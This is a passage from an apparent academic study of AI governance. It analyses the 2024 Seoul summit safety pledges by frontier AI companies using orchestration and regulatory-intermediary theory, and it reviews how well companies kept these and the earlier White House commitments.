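The European Parliament passed the AI Act, with binding rules and fines, in March 2024, but most provisions would not apply until two years after the act entered into force. China already had binding rules on generative AI, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as intended more to control information than to protect individuals. China had also relaxed some of these rules for fear of stifling its own industry.

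Britain had no comparable law. It relied on existing sector regulators and gave them £10 million to build their expertise. Its AI Safety Institute depended on companies' permission to test their models.

A country can also regulate companies headquartered elsewhere by setting conditions for products on its own market. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) notes that EU regulation shapes the rules companies follow internationally. In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) boasted that all the leading AI companies had chosen the UK for their European headquarters. His government could have proposed a law on models offered in Britain, even though it could not have stopped a Californian company from training one in California. Limited jurisdiction explains well why neither convener could impose the Seoul text on all sixteen companies, but it is a weaker explanation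 of why Britain made no rule of its own.

Rotating the host further weakens the conveners' influence. France, the host after Seoul, was the home government of one signatory, Mistral, and could rely on EU law. India was the home government of the four Indian developers that signed in New Delhi, and Switzerland, the next host, is home to none of the known signatories. Each host also inherits promises that it did not obtain, whereas a British statute would have stayed in force whoever held the next summit. Bhatti told MPs that Britain stood ready to work with France on continuing the "legacy" of Bletchley and Seoul, but Britain could not require France to do so, and in the end it declined to endorse the Paris statement.

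### What a convener could offer

A convener that cannot compel companies has to offer them an inducement, and the best documented one is publicity. The UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments included statements from people speaking for or advising thirteen of the sixteen signatories, all but Mistral, Naver and Samsung. Some mentioned their companies' own work. Nick Clegg of Meta brought up Llama 3, then the company's latest openly released model, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI mentioned her company's Preparedness Framework.

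The press release also included endorsements. South Korea's minister, Lee Jong-ho, was confident that the commitments would become best practice across the industry. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks.

Access to leaders is documented too, more for Bletchley than for Seoul. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that the chief executives of leading AI companies had met at Bletchley for the first time with the countries most advanced in using the technology. At Seoul, most meetings were virtual, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Ministers did hold a session that included people from industry.

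Testing expertise is harder to count as an inducement. The British state had some. It had put £100 million into an AI safety taskforce, and by May 2024 its institute had tested models before their release and was about to open an office in San Francisco. A company might well value a second opinion on national security risks from people with access to intelligence. But Sunak described the companies as the ones doing the favour, saying they had "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models".

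The prospect of legislation should be the strongest inducement, because a company may accept a mild promise to avoid a strict law. Natorski uses the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's term for this, the "shadow" of hierarchy. Private parties bargain differently when a state could impose a rule on them. There was some prospect of legislation in Britain. In February 2024 the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out a case for future binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024) reported that this was the first time the government had recognised that voluntary commitments might not be enough.

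The threat was fairly mild. The government gave no details of the requirements when it announced them, and in May Bhatti would say only that the government was not afraid to legislate "when the time is right". In the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* (2024), Microsoft's Hugh Milward welcomed the February document and asked for "responsible and flexible regulation", which suggests the firm did not feel under pressure. Labour was more definite. With a general election coming, Bryant promised a law that would make the most powerful developers report before training models above a capability threshold, test them for safety and protect their information.

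There is good evidence that all these inducements existed in some form, but it is much harder to show that any of them changed a company's mind. None of the company statements in the press release mentions fear of a law, though companies would probably leave that out even if it had been decisive. Several of the firms had already published safety policies before Seoul, so signing required little more of them.

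### Testing the choice between delegation and orchestration

In their article on delegation and orchestration, Abbott and colleagues explain why a governor would choose one or the other. Five of their reasons are relevant to the summits.

| Factor | Favours delegation | Favours orchestration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity for hard control | The governor has wide powers to make and enforce law | Its mandate, money or powers are limited |
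| Veto players | Few others can block a formal grant of authority | Many can, so a less conspicuous route helps |
| Credit and blame | The governor wants credit for the result | It wants to be able to deny responsibility |
| Salience | The goal matters enough to pay for control | The goal matters less, and volunteers are cheaper |
| Supply of third parties | The governor can replace an agent that slacks | There are few alternatives, so the threat of replacement is empty |

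The evidence is best for Britain, whose ministers explained their reasons at length. The record on capacity is mixed. Parliament could have delegated to the AI Safety Institute, in the ordinary way, the legal power to examine models before their release in Britain, but it could not have given the institute effective power over laboratories abroad. Abbott and colleagues say that a governor acting outside its formal authority will usually orchestrate, partly because orchestration arouses less suspicion among those the governor wants to influence. Britain's limited jurisdiction fits that part of the theory well.

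The veto-player explanation fits the absence of international rules better than the absence of domestic ones. A binding agreement that covered the signatories would have needed the consent of several rival governments. Roberts and colleagues describe how states see AI as a source of competitive advantage, and how the EU, the US and China disagreed about what to do. The US Senate would also have had to approve a treaty. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faced no such obstacle to a domestic bill. The explanation has another weakness, because orchestration gets past veto players by attracting little notice, and the Bletchley Park summit, which the American vice-president attended, was conspicuous.

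The British government plainly wanted credit, which counts against the theory, because Abbott and colleagues expect a governor that wants credit to prefer an agent it controls closely. Sunak said that the achievements of Bletchley would "tip the balance in favour of humanity", and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke of capitalising on the "Bletchley Effect". No statement by a minister supports the idea that voluntary pledges were also meant to protect ministers from blame, though the suspicion is reasonable, since a broken promise is the company's fault. Nor would that motive explain why the government associated itself so closely with the result.

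Salience is the bigger problem for the theory. In his October 2023 speech, Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and he quoted a statement by hundreds of experts that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework" and that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to keep people safe. The theory implies that he should then have chosen hard control, but he said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Seven months later, Bryant used Sunak's phrase against the government, asking whether companies were still marking their own homework.

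The British government could not easily claim that the danger had low salience after publishing an intelligence assessment and spending £100 million on the problem, although Sunak did play it down a little by telling people they need not lose sleep over it. He said he was waiting to legislate because nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. None of the five factors covers that reason. The nearest thing in the article is the trade-off between expertise and control, but Britain was building its expertise inside the state.

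Third parties were scarce. In October 2023, according to Sunak, the only people testing the safety of AI were its developers. By May 2024, Bhatti could name new state-backed bodies in the US, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. Abbott and colleagues argue that scarcity harms both orchestration and delegation, but delegation more, so it tends to favour orchestration. It is also a good reason to use no third party at all.

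If ministers dealt with the companies directly, the summits were a case of collaboration, not delegation or orchestration. The theory is about how governments choose between delegation and orchestration, so a case of collaboration cannot disprove it. This defense is fair, but if we accept it, the conditions that fit the theory well (jurisdiction, foreign veto players and scarcity) no longer support it either.

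The reply also works better for some factors than for others. The prediction about credit depends on how closely the governor controls its third party, so it doesn't apply when there is no third party. A prime minister who announces a deal he has made himself gets the credit directly. The prediction about salience assumes that governors go to more trouble to gain control when they care more about an issue, which should apply just as well to a choice between passing a law and asking for a pledge. Sunak's government said it cared a great deal, yet it asked for pledges instead of passing a law.

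A more likely explanation is that the government also wanted economic benefits from the companies. Sunak called it a point of principle that Britain would always have a presumption in favour of innovation, and he expected leadership on safety to attract jobs and investment. When Bryant pressed Bhatti about voluntary agreements, the minister cited almost £2 billion of recent investment and said that Scale AI, an American firm, had put a headquarters in the UK. Abbott and colleagues give much attention to what a governor needs from third parties, but the summits suggest that what it needs from its targets, here the AI companies, can matter as much.

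### A step towards law or a substitute for it

The comparison with no governance, which Abbott and colleagues think fair where delegation is not viable, gives different results for different companies. Mistral was about to come under the EU's AI Act, and Zhipu already had to follow Chinese rules, though on other matters. For the American firms, promising not to release a model whose risks they could not control went beyond their reporting duties at home. No law in 2024 covered all sixteen firms, so no governance is the right comparison for the pledges as a common minimum.

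Another argument for pledges is that voluntary agreements lead to firmer ones. The Carnegie Endowment expects binding treaties to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, but thinks norms and non-binding agreements can gradually become part of institutions. Belfield describes how a duty to notify a government of a training run could become a duty to assess its risks, and eventually a requirement to get prior approval. He would use the summits to develop common safeguards along the way. His model is nuclear energy, where the international regime took decades to build, so the comparison is less reassuring for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

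Many of the people who welcomed the Seoul pledges assumed that law would follow. Bengio said that the commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield called it a significant step towards effective regulation. The government included these remarks in its own press release, although it had no bill to offer at the time. Of the thirteen statements from people connected with signatories, only those of Hendrycks and IBM's Christina Montgomery mention regulation. The others mostly talk about best practices, norms and collaboration.

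The opposite view is that pledges give governments an excuse to wait. On the day of Sunak's October speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised the reluctance to regulate AI before understanding it, saying this approach favours the industry (University of Oxford, 2023). Roberts and colleagues are also doubtful about voluntary schemes. They note that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had since worked with it on the policy tools it proposed. They also mention the Partnership on AI, which technology companies set up with academics and civil society groups. The digital rights group Access Now left it in 2020 after concluding that it had failed to change its member companies' attitudes.

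Neither example shows that a voluntary scheme delayed a law. The British case counts against the stronger form of the claim. Sunak announced his reluctance to regulate a week before the Bletchley summit and seven months before the Seoul pledges, so the pledges cannot have caused it. The EU took part in Bletchley and still passed its AI Act, so summit diplomacy does not stop legislators who have already decided to pass a law.

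More plausibly, the pledges only made it easier for a government already reluctant to legislate to stay that way. The law firm A&O Shearman's *What is in store for UK AI* reports that the February 2024 document explained why voluntary commitments, including those from Bletchley, would not suffice on their own. Three months later, the same government obtained another set of voluntary commitments and presented it as a historic first. Ministers might have done this whether they saw the pledges as a stopgap or hoped never to legislate. A draft bill or a target date would have helped to show which was true, but Bhatti offered neither. The pledges were probably still worth getting from companies and laboratories beyond Britain's reach, but they are harder to defend as Britain's way of governing models sold in Britain, where Parliament could have made a rule.

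## Who is the intermediary when governments deal with companies directly

Even without a law, Britain and South Korea could have asked an institute, a university or an auditing firm to check the promises they obtained at Seoul by reading the companies' frameworks and reporting on them. Nothing in the published pledges or the governments' announcements shows that they did. But others have since tested models, compared frameworks and written guidance on thresholds, and under a loose enough definition any of them might count as the intermediary.

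Seven readings are worth considering. There may be no intermediary between the governments and the companies, or the intermediary may be the company itself, an industry association, a state safety institute or an independent evaluator. The other two readings assign the roles differently, with a host government acting for other states or a company acting on its own users.

### Three tests and one promise

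The theorists' definitions supply three tests for an intermediary. A candidate meets the position test if it stands between the convener and the company. Abbott and colleagues describe the intermediary as a go-between that makes regulation at least partly indirect. The candidate meets the enlistment test if the convener recruited or supported it for this purpose, as orchestration theory requires. It meets the conduct test if it acts on what the company does, since in both theories an intermediary is meant to change the target's behaviour.

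Orchestration requires all three, and the third party must also be willing. RIT's enlistment requirement is easier to meet, because a regulator may simply write a rule and expect somebody to act on it. The words "for this purpose" matter in both cases, because paying an institute to study AI is not the same as asking it to check a pledge.

The promise to set thresholds is a useful example for comparing the readings. Suppose a company decides that a model is intolerably risky once it could seriously help an amateur build a biological weapon. Somebody has to choose that threshold, check that it is sensible, test the model against it, and notice if the company later moves it. At Seoul the companies promised to choose the thresholds and test their models against them. They added that trusted actors, including home governments, should have some input "as appropriate". The UK government wrote in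 its press release that companies "will" take this input, which is slightly firmer than what they signed.

Researchers have applied RIT to AI before. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) builds on the theory to propose private regulators for AI companies. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), traces the idea to a preprint that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield released in December 2019. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) uses RIT to describe the companies that rent out computing power as regulatory intermediaries. These works propose intermediaries for rules that a government might adopt, but they don't address whether the summit pledges already have one. Orchestration theory seems to have been used even less in writing on AI.

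### A pledge with nobody in between

On the simplest reading, the conveners approached the companies, the companies agreed, and the governments announced the result. The theorists call this collaboration.

The biological threshold then involves very few parties. The conveners get the company to promise a threshold. The company chooses it, tests its model and publishes what it did. Its home government may offer advice if asked, but the company can decline the advice without breaking its promise. No outsider is obliged to check whether the company later changes the threshold.

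This reading is straightforward and fits what the conveners and companies said in public, but it describes the day of the announcement much better than the months afterwards. Many initiatives like the UN's Global Compact also bring in private actors, so a pledge that began as pure collaboration could later acquire an intermediary.

### The company as its own intermediary

The Seoul text is deliberately vague, so someone has to turn it into instructions engineers can follow. In the RIT model, an intermediary typically does this. Under the Seoul pledge, the companies do it themselves. Each interprets the pledge by writing a safety framework and then applies that framework to itself.

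*Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) gives this reading some support. It suggests that a firm's in-house processes for handling a regulation can count as unofficial intermediation. Its example is a corporate diversity policy, which stands between a country's rules on diversity and the managers who hire people. A safety framework does something similar for the managers who release models.

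A company cannot stand between the convener and itself, so it meets the test of position only if we split it up, with the safety team or a board committee as the intermediary and the people who build and sell the model as the target. There is some basis for this split. The companies promised to assign roles and resources for keeping the pledges, and Brès and colleagues mention compliance managers as people who act as intermediaries without having been given the title. The safety team would test the model against the biological threshold and tell the product team to wait. But whether the product team waits depends on the chief executive, who is in charge of both teams.

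It is also hard to say what role is left for the regulator. The company chooses the threshold, which is the part of the rule that matters, and it also interprets the rule and has to obey it. When one actor has all three roles in a three-party model, "self-regulation" is a clearer name. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes AI laboratories' voluntary commitments in general on these grounds, including those from Seoul. Laboratories design the commitments, define the risks, select the evaluation criteria and revise all of it unilaterally. The paper credits them with investing more in safety than any law required, but rates their commitments as failing on four of its six dimensions and strained on the other two.

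### An association the companies founded

The Frontier Model Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit that works on risks to public safety and national security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined before the autumn of 2024. The Forum pointed out in August 2024 that all of its members had signed the Seoul commitments, so all of them are targets.

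Under RIT, an association that assists its member companies can still be an intermediary. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) write in *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* that intermediaries may assist regulators, targets or both. But an association has to be somewhat separate from its members, and the Frontier Model Forum has little separation. According to its *Our purpose*, the founding companies would settle its charter, governance and funding, and an advisory board of people from more varied backgrounds would guide its strategy.

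The Frontier Model Forum fails the test of enlistment. The companies set it up before the first summit, and neither convener announced any role for it at Seoul. It does deal with governments, and its list of publications includes comments to the American safety institute on chemical and biological models and to NIST, the American standards agency, on the misuse of powerful models. In these comments the Forum conveys the industry's views to officials. An intermediary can do that too, but nobody had given the Forum a rule to pass on to companies.

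On the test of conduct, the Frontier Model Forum does rather well for a body with no powers. It published a brief on thresholds in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), based on discussions among member firms and biosafety experts, followed in May, and a report on how members choose their thresholds came out in June. So for the line about amateurs and biological weapons, the Forum would bring the companies' specialists together, work out how to word and test such a line, and publish the advice, but it would not check whether members followed it.

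The Forum's advice also shows how an interpreter can slightly change a rule. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a threshold indicates when a model's potential risks "warrant deeper inspection" and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. At Seoul, a threshold was the point at which severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The two definitions are compatible, since both allow for safeguards. But in its June report the Forum writes that development or deployment "may be paused" at a threshold, while the Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the threshold. Someone who learned about thresholds from the Forum would expect slightly less of the companies than they had promised.

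The Frontier Model Forum also wants companies to implement their frameworks in more similar ways, so that outsiders can compare their assurances. This is useful because two thresholds that use different units are almost impossible to compare. Harmonisation went less well in consumer goods. Brès and colleagues describe how global retailers, faced with many codes on working conditions and suppliers tired of audits, offered to harmonise the codes. This put strict and lax codes on the same footing, and the strict ones lost much of their value. There is no evidence that the Forum has had this effect. A common standard weaker than what its most careful member had already published would be a sign of it.

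### Institutes with no power to inspect

AI safety institutes resemble inspectors more than any other body involved does, but they have little of an inspector's legal authority. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. That was the position in October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit. Without regulatory powers, an institute cannot order a company to hand over a model or postpone a release, so it can test only what the company lets it test.

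The governments at Seoul had a good opportunity to give the institutes more to do. On 21 May 2024, the day of the company pledges, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a separate text on the institutes and similar public bodies. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) commends these bodies for research, testing and guidance, and sets out an ambition to build an international network. It does not mention the company pledges, so on the published record, governments supported the institutes but did not ask them to check whether companies kept their promises.

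The companies' own text provides for an unnamed "appointed body" to receive details withheld from the public. A home government could presumably name that body by letter, without a new law. Its companies would then have an expected recipient for their confidential test results, but they would still only have to share them "as appropriate", and the recipient could not compel them to.

It is also unclear whether an institute counts as an intermediary, because it belongs to a government. In their article on delegation, Abbott and colleagues allow for third parties that are internal to the governor, such as its own civil service. If we treat the British institute that way, the British government is delegating to it, since ministers can change its task or close it. If we treat the institute as the government itself, the government is dealing with the company directly, which is collaboration. Neither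 view makes the arrangement orchestration, because the government has hard control over its institute, even though neither of them has such control over a laboratory in California.

An institute that belongs to a different government could be a third party in the fuller sense, but only some governments have one. Araujo and colleagues list seven jurisdictions with such institutes: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Three of these were home governments of signatories. By this count, five of the original sixteen companies had no home institute, because they were based in South Korea, China or the United Arab Emirates, though Bhatti had told MPs about a South Korean body in May. In China, Araujo and colleagues found a network of safety organisations with little government involvement.

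The EU's AI Office is the exception because it has the power to regulate the whole AI market in the European Union. But that power comes from the AI Act, so the office could act against a company for breaking the Seoul pledge only if the company had also breached the Act.

For the biological threshold, an institute may well be the most competent party available, because it can employ people who know what an amateur would need and test whether a model supplies it. The company then decides what the result means. Araujo and colleagues describe one of the institutes' functions as a bridge between governments, industry and society, which is close to the role of an intermediary. They also report that some critics worry the institutes' productive closeness to industry might affect their impartiality.

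### Evaluators that nobody appointed

Many people outside government and industry are interested in the frameworks. Brès and colleagues offer a good way to sort these outsiders into four types of intermediary, based on whether a recognised authority endorses them and whether written procedures govern their work.

Formal intermediaries have an official mandate and a procedure, like the auditors who inspect Chinese factories for the Fair Labor Association. Interpretive intermediaries have an official mandate but a loosely defined job. Large audit firms became interpretive intermediaries when they moved from checking labour standards to advising governments on new rules about forced labour. Alternative intermediaries are well organised but have no official mandate. Emergent intermediaries have neither a mandate nor a procedure, and regulators often don't anticipate them. In Rugmark, a scheme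 against child labour in carpet-making, workers' families turned out to care more about good schools than about some of the workplace rules, and the scheme began to offer more education.

METR's comparison of company policies is alternative intermediation. No convener asked for it, but METR works through a fixed list of elements and records which policies contain them. On thresholds, for example, METR found that nine companies' policies define dangerous capabilities that would trigger further action. A journalist or researcher who reads one framework and criticizes it publicly is closer to the emergent type. Outside firms that a company invites to test a model before release, as the Seoul text encourages, are a separate case because the target chooses its own examiner.

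A rater would compare two companies' biological thresholds and point out which is vaguer, or note that one company has quietly changed its threshold. An invited evaluator would run the experiment. Neither can force the company to do anything, so both can influence it only through argument and embarrassment.

Whether the conveners enlisted these people depends on the theory. Under orchestration theory they did not, because they offered the raters no support. Under RIT there is a decent case that they did, tacitly. The companies had to publish their frameworks, and the government's press release included Ben Garfinkel's remark about the public judging them. It is reasonable to infer that the conveners expected outsiders to read the frameworks, but not that they relied on anyone in particular.

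METR also had some influence before there was a rule to check. It wrote about "responsible scaling policies", an early name for safety frameworks, in September 2023, the same month Anthropic announced its own. Brès and colleagues think informal roles like this, early in a rule's development, may matter more than formally monitoring the rule.

An unofficial rater can later gain official backing. The Access to Medicine Index, which ranks drug companies on how much they help people in poor countries get medicines, began as a Dutch non-profit's project and won official endorsement after some struggle. A summit host would need almost no resources to endorse a rating of AI frameworks.

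When a government wants an intermediary, it tends to choose one that already exists, and that can also be an industry's preferred body. Drillers disclose the chemicals they use in fracking on FracFocus, a website with strong ties to the oil and gas industry. It existed before most American states required disclosure, and it looked like a government site. Of the 24 states that went on to regulate disclosure, 22 endorsed it. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't hide who supports it, so the comparison is only about timing.

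Brès and colleagues suspect that business-oriented intermediaries can deter others from appearing. There is no sign of this in AI so far, and the Forum cites METR's comparison of policies in its own work.

### When the roles move

In the remaining readings, someone other than the company or the convener takes the place at one end of the chain.

The first candidate is the host government. Abbott and colleagues accept that a state can be an intermediary, for example when it helps bring other states into line with a UN Security Council decision. At Seoul, Britain and South Korea dealt with the companies while many other states attended the summit. One could therefore treat the other states as the governors, the hosts as their intermediary and the companies as the target.

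The order of events counts against this. The hosts announced the companies' pledges on the first day of the summit. The agreement by 27 nations to develop shared thresholds for severe risks came at the end, according to the UK government. So when the hosts obtained the pledges, the other states had no shared threshold for them to pass on, and no public document shows that those states had commissioned the hosts to negotiate. If the 27 nations agreed a threshold for biological weapons, it could still reach the companies, because their thresholds should align with their home governments' agreements. But it would reach them through those governments, and the host would have no role unless it was one of them.

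The company is a much better candidate for intermediary when its users are the target. A company that promises to keep a model from helping amateurs with biological weapons keeps that promise mostly by governing other people. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, closes accounts and sets terms for business customers. It also chooses the biological threshold that it enforces against users.

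This reading passes all three tests once the target changes to users, with the company standing between them and the governments. The conveners enlisted the company with its consent and gave it political endorsement. The company has considerable power over users' conduct. It also shares the governments' goal to a fair degree, since no company wants its product named in a terrorism trial. The investors who signed the Principles for Responsible Investment had the same double role.

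Using an AI company as the intermediary has limits. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, but once it has released the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, anyone with the hardware can use the model without going through the company. Downstream developers, who modify another company's model or build a product around it, are another difficulty. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises an argument for starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developer before regulating these firms directly, which amounts to using the original developer as the intermediary. The paper also notes that watching individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that watching training runs does not.

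Most importantly, treating users as the target fits only the promises about misuse. The companies also promised to protect unreleased weights and, in extreme cases, not to develop a model at all. Those promises don't involve customers, so the company is again the target.

### Who performed each stage

The grid shows how actors divided the work across the five regulatory stages, in the Seoul commitments and in later action on them. "Empty" means the published pledges and statements record no role for that actor.

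| Actor | Agenda-setting | Negotiation | Implementation | Monitoring | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conveners | Made company pledges part of the summit | Brokered and announced the wording | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Other home governments | US only, through the White House pledges of 2023 | Empty | Advice on thresholds, if companies seek it | Confidential details, if companies share them | Empty |
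| Companies | Several had already published frameworks | Agreed the wording | Choose thresholds, write frameworks, apply safeguards | Test their own models | Hold back their own models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Empty | Empty | Guidance on frameworks and thresholds | Empty | Empty |
| Safety institutes | Empty | Empty | Research and guidance | Test some models with permission, but not adherence to the pledges | Empty |
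| Independent evaluators and raters | METR wrote about such policies in 2023 | Empty | Testing for companies that invite them | Compare published frameworks | Publicity |

Thirteen of the thirty cells are empty. Some of these gaps are harmless, because negotiating a page and a half of text doesn't require six actors, and private talks may have involved people whose part never became public. The gaps in the conveners' row matter more, because they show that the conveners' role ends after the announcement. The gaps in the last column also matter more, because the only entries there are a company's promise to restrain itself and the bad publicity it might suffer if it doesn't.

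Companies are the only actors with a part at every stage. The monitoring column lists more actors than the enforcement column, but the conveners have not instructed any of the outsiders in it to check the pledges. The institutes have a mandate to test models, which is a different task. A company could break its promise to publish a threshold and still pass an institute's test with a safe model, or keep the promise and fail the test.

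### Which readings the definitions support

The table sets the readings against the tests and adds what we should expect to see if each were right.

| Reading | Position | Enlistment | Conduct | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intermediary | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Promises stay close to what companies already did, and pressure fades when the convener loses interest |
| Company as its own intermediary | Only if we divide the company | Partly | Yes | Thresholds loosen when keeping them becomes expensive |
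| Frontier Model Forum | Partly | No | Through guidance | Members' frameworks grow alike, and the Forum never publicly faults a member |
| Safety institutes | Partly | Not to check the pledges | Through test results | Findings about models, but no verdicts on whether companies kept their word |
| Independent evaluators and raters | Yes | Tacitly at most | Through publicity | Companies improve what raters can see, and improve it most where customers or legislators care |
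| Host government for other states | Yes, with states as governors | No | Partly | Thresholds agreed among states reach companies through the host |
| Company towards its users | Yes, with users as target | Yes | Yes | Firm action on misuse, and little on risks inside the company |

By orchestration theory's definitions, the pledges as the governments made them are best described as collaboration. RIT defines intermediaries more broadly, so the evaluators and raters count as tacit intermediaries. Both can be true because the conveners enlisted no intermediaries, and the evaluators and raters took on the role without being asked.

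The user reading also follows from the definitions. It explains how the pledges might restrain an amateur with dangerous intentions, but not who restrains the company.

The Forum and the institutes are borderline cases. The Forum acts on the pledges, but the conveners did not commission it to do so. The institutes' commission does not extend to the pledges, though they would be easier to bring within the definition because a government would only have to extend an instruction to its own staff. The other two readings stretch the definitions too far. A company acting on itself involves no third party, and a host acting for other states had neither a commission nor a common threshold to deliver.

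The predictions are harder to tell apart than the definitions. Several companies had frameworks before Seoul, and Britain declined to endorse the statement from the summit where the frameworks were due. Both facts fit the reading without an intermediary, but a weak intermediary would have produced much the same evidence. A better test is who reacts when a company changes a threshold. If a minister reacts, the pledge is working as collaboration. If a rater reacts after comparing the old and new versions, the rater is acting as RIT's tacit intermediary. If nobody reacts until a journalist calls, there was probably no intermediary.

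Calling the pledges orchestration would add little to calling them voluntary agreements, and it could mislead. The conveners did orchestrate in the broad sense of Abbott and Snidal's early papers, since they encouraged companies to adopt frameworks and praised them for it. But a reader who knows the later, narrower definition will take "governments orchestrated the Seoul commitments" to mean that an intermediary is influencing the companies on the governments' behalf.

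The theory is more useful for separating two things that "voluntary" can suggest, that no law compelled the companies to sign and that nobody checks whether they keep their pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) calls the summits "a key generative process for voluntary commitments", and most writing on the subject uses similar language. Fairtrade's standards are voluntary in the first sense, but its producers still have to let auditors in. If Britain and South Korea had asked METR or one of the institutes to report on every company's framework in time for Paris, and paid for the work, the pledges would have been just as voluntary as they are now, but they would have had an intermediary.

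## Who monitors the pledges, what they found and whom they depend on

The conveners asked nobody to check the pledges, but several groups have done so. Four researchers scored companies on the White House commitments of 2023, METR tracks which companies have published a safety framework, and two other organisations grade the companies. These groups have learned a fair amount about what companies publish but rather less about what companies do.

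### Scoring the White House commitments

The oldest pledges have had the most systematic check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores all sixteen signatories: the first seven, eight more that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The White House text describes what companies will do but seldom specifies how much is enough, so the researchers broke its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

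A company earns a point on a question if its own public documents show that it took the relevant action. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company's total is its share of the 30 points, based on evidence up to the end of 2024.

The average was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four points (13.3%). The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the pledges partly described what those firms were already doing.

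The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership directly added only about three percentage points to each member's score, through one point on the question about a forum that shares information on risks. Some of the other ten companies hardly develop models, so parts of the pledges suited them badly.

Companies did worst on securing their model weights, with an average score of 22.9% in the results section and 17% in the abstract. The two figures differ because Palantir, a data-analysis firm, has all three available points in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among the companies with none. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34.4% and eight companies scored zero. Companies may have good reason to keep quiet about their security, but a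 reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the American safety institute test their models. Companies averaged 92.2% for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many earned those points because they made no models that generate either. The eight that did averaged 83.9%.

Some of the points were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta also counted its public releases about its models' capabilities and limits as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for information that went beyond public disclosure.

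A company could score zero without breaking its word, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. It could also score a point for something it would have done without the pledge. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report about six months after signing, saying what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its pledges, including the Seoul ones, though the researchers don't claim that the actions are sufficient.

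### Who published a framework after Seoul

One Seoul promise is easier to check, since a company either published a safety framework by the Paris summit or it didn't. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks in September 2024 and another 13 that had promised one at Seoul, so only three of the sixteen original signatories had a framework four months after signing. By March 2025, the month after Paris, METR counted twelve companies. European rules were also on their way, so the summit may not be the only cause. But the number tripled in the six months around the deadline, which is about the best evidence there is that a summit pledge changed what companies did.

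It is less clear exactly how many met the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the signatories, lists twelve with a framework. An older, undated copy included Nvidia among those without one, which would have left eleven.

METR's count stayed at twelve from March 2025 to December, ten months after the deadline. Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR lists two others separately: IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance without a policy on severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. On a strict reading, eight of the twenty signatories had not kept their central promise.

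Nine of the eleven American signatories had a framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories did. Mistral, the only French signatory, missed the deadline set for the Paris summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in the summer of 2026. The index's reviewers also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

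The Seoul text commits companies to publishing a framework and specifies what it should contain. Every signatory also promised, in the extreme case, neither to develop nor to deploy a model. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company policies found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI set both, while Cohere set neither. By the end of 2025, therefore, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had a published policy covering both.

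### How the frameworks score

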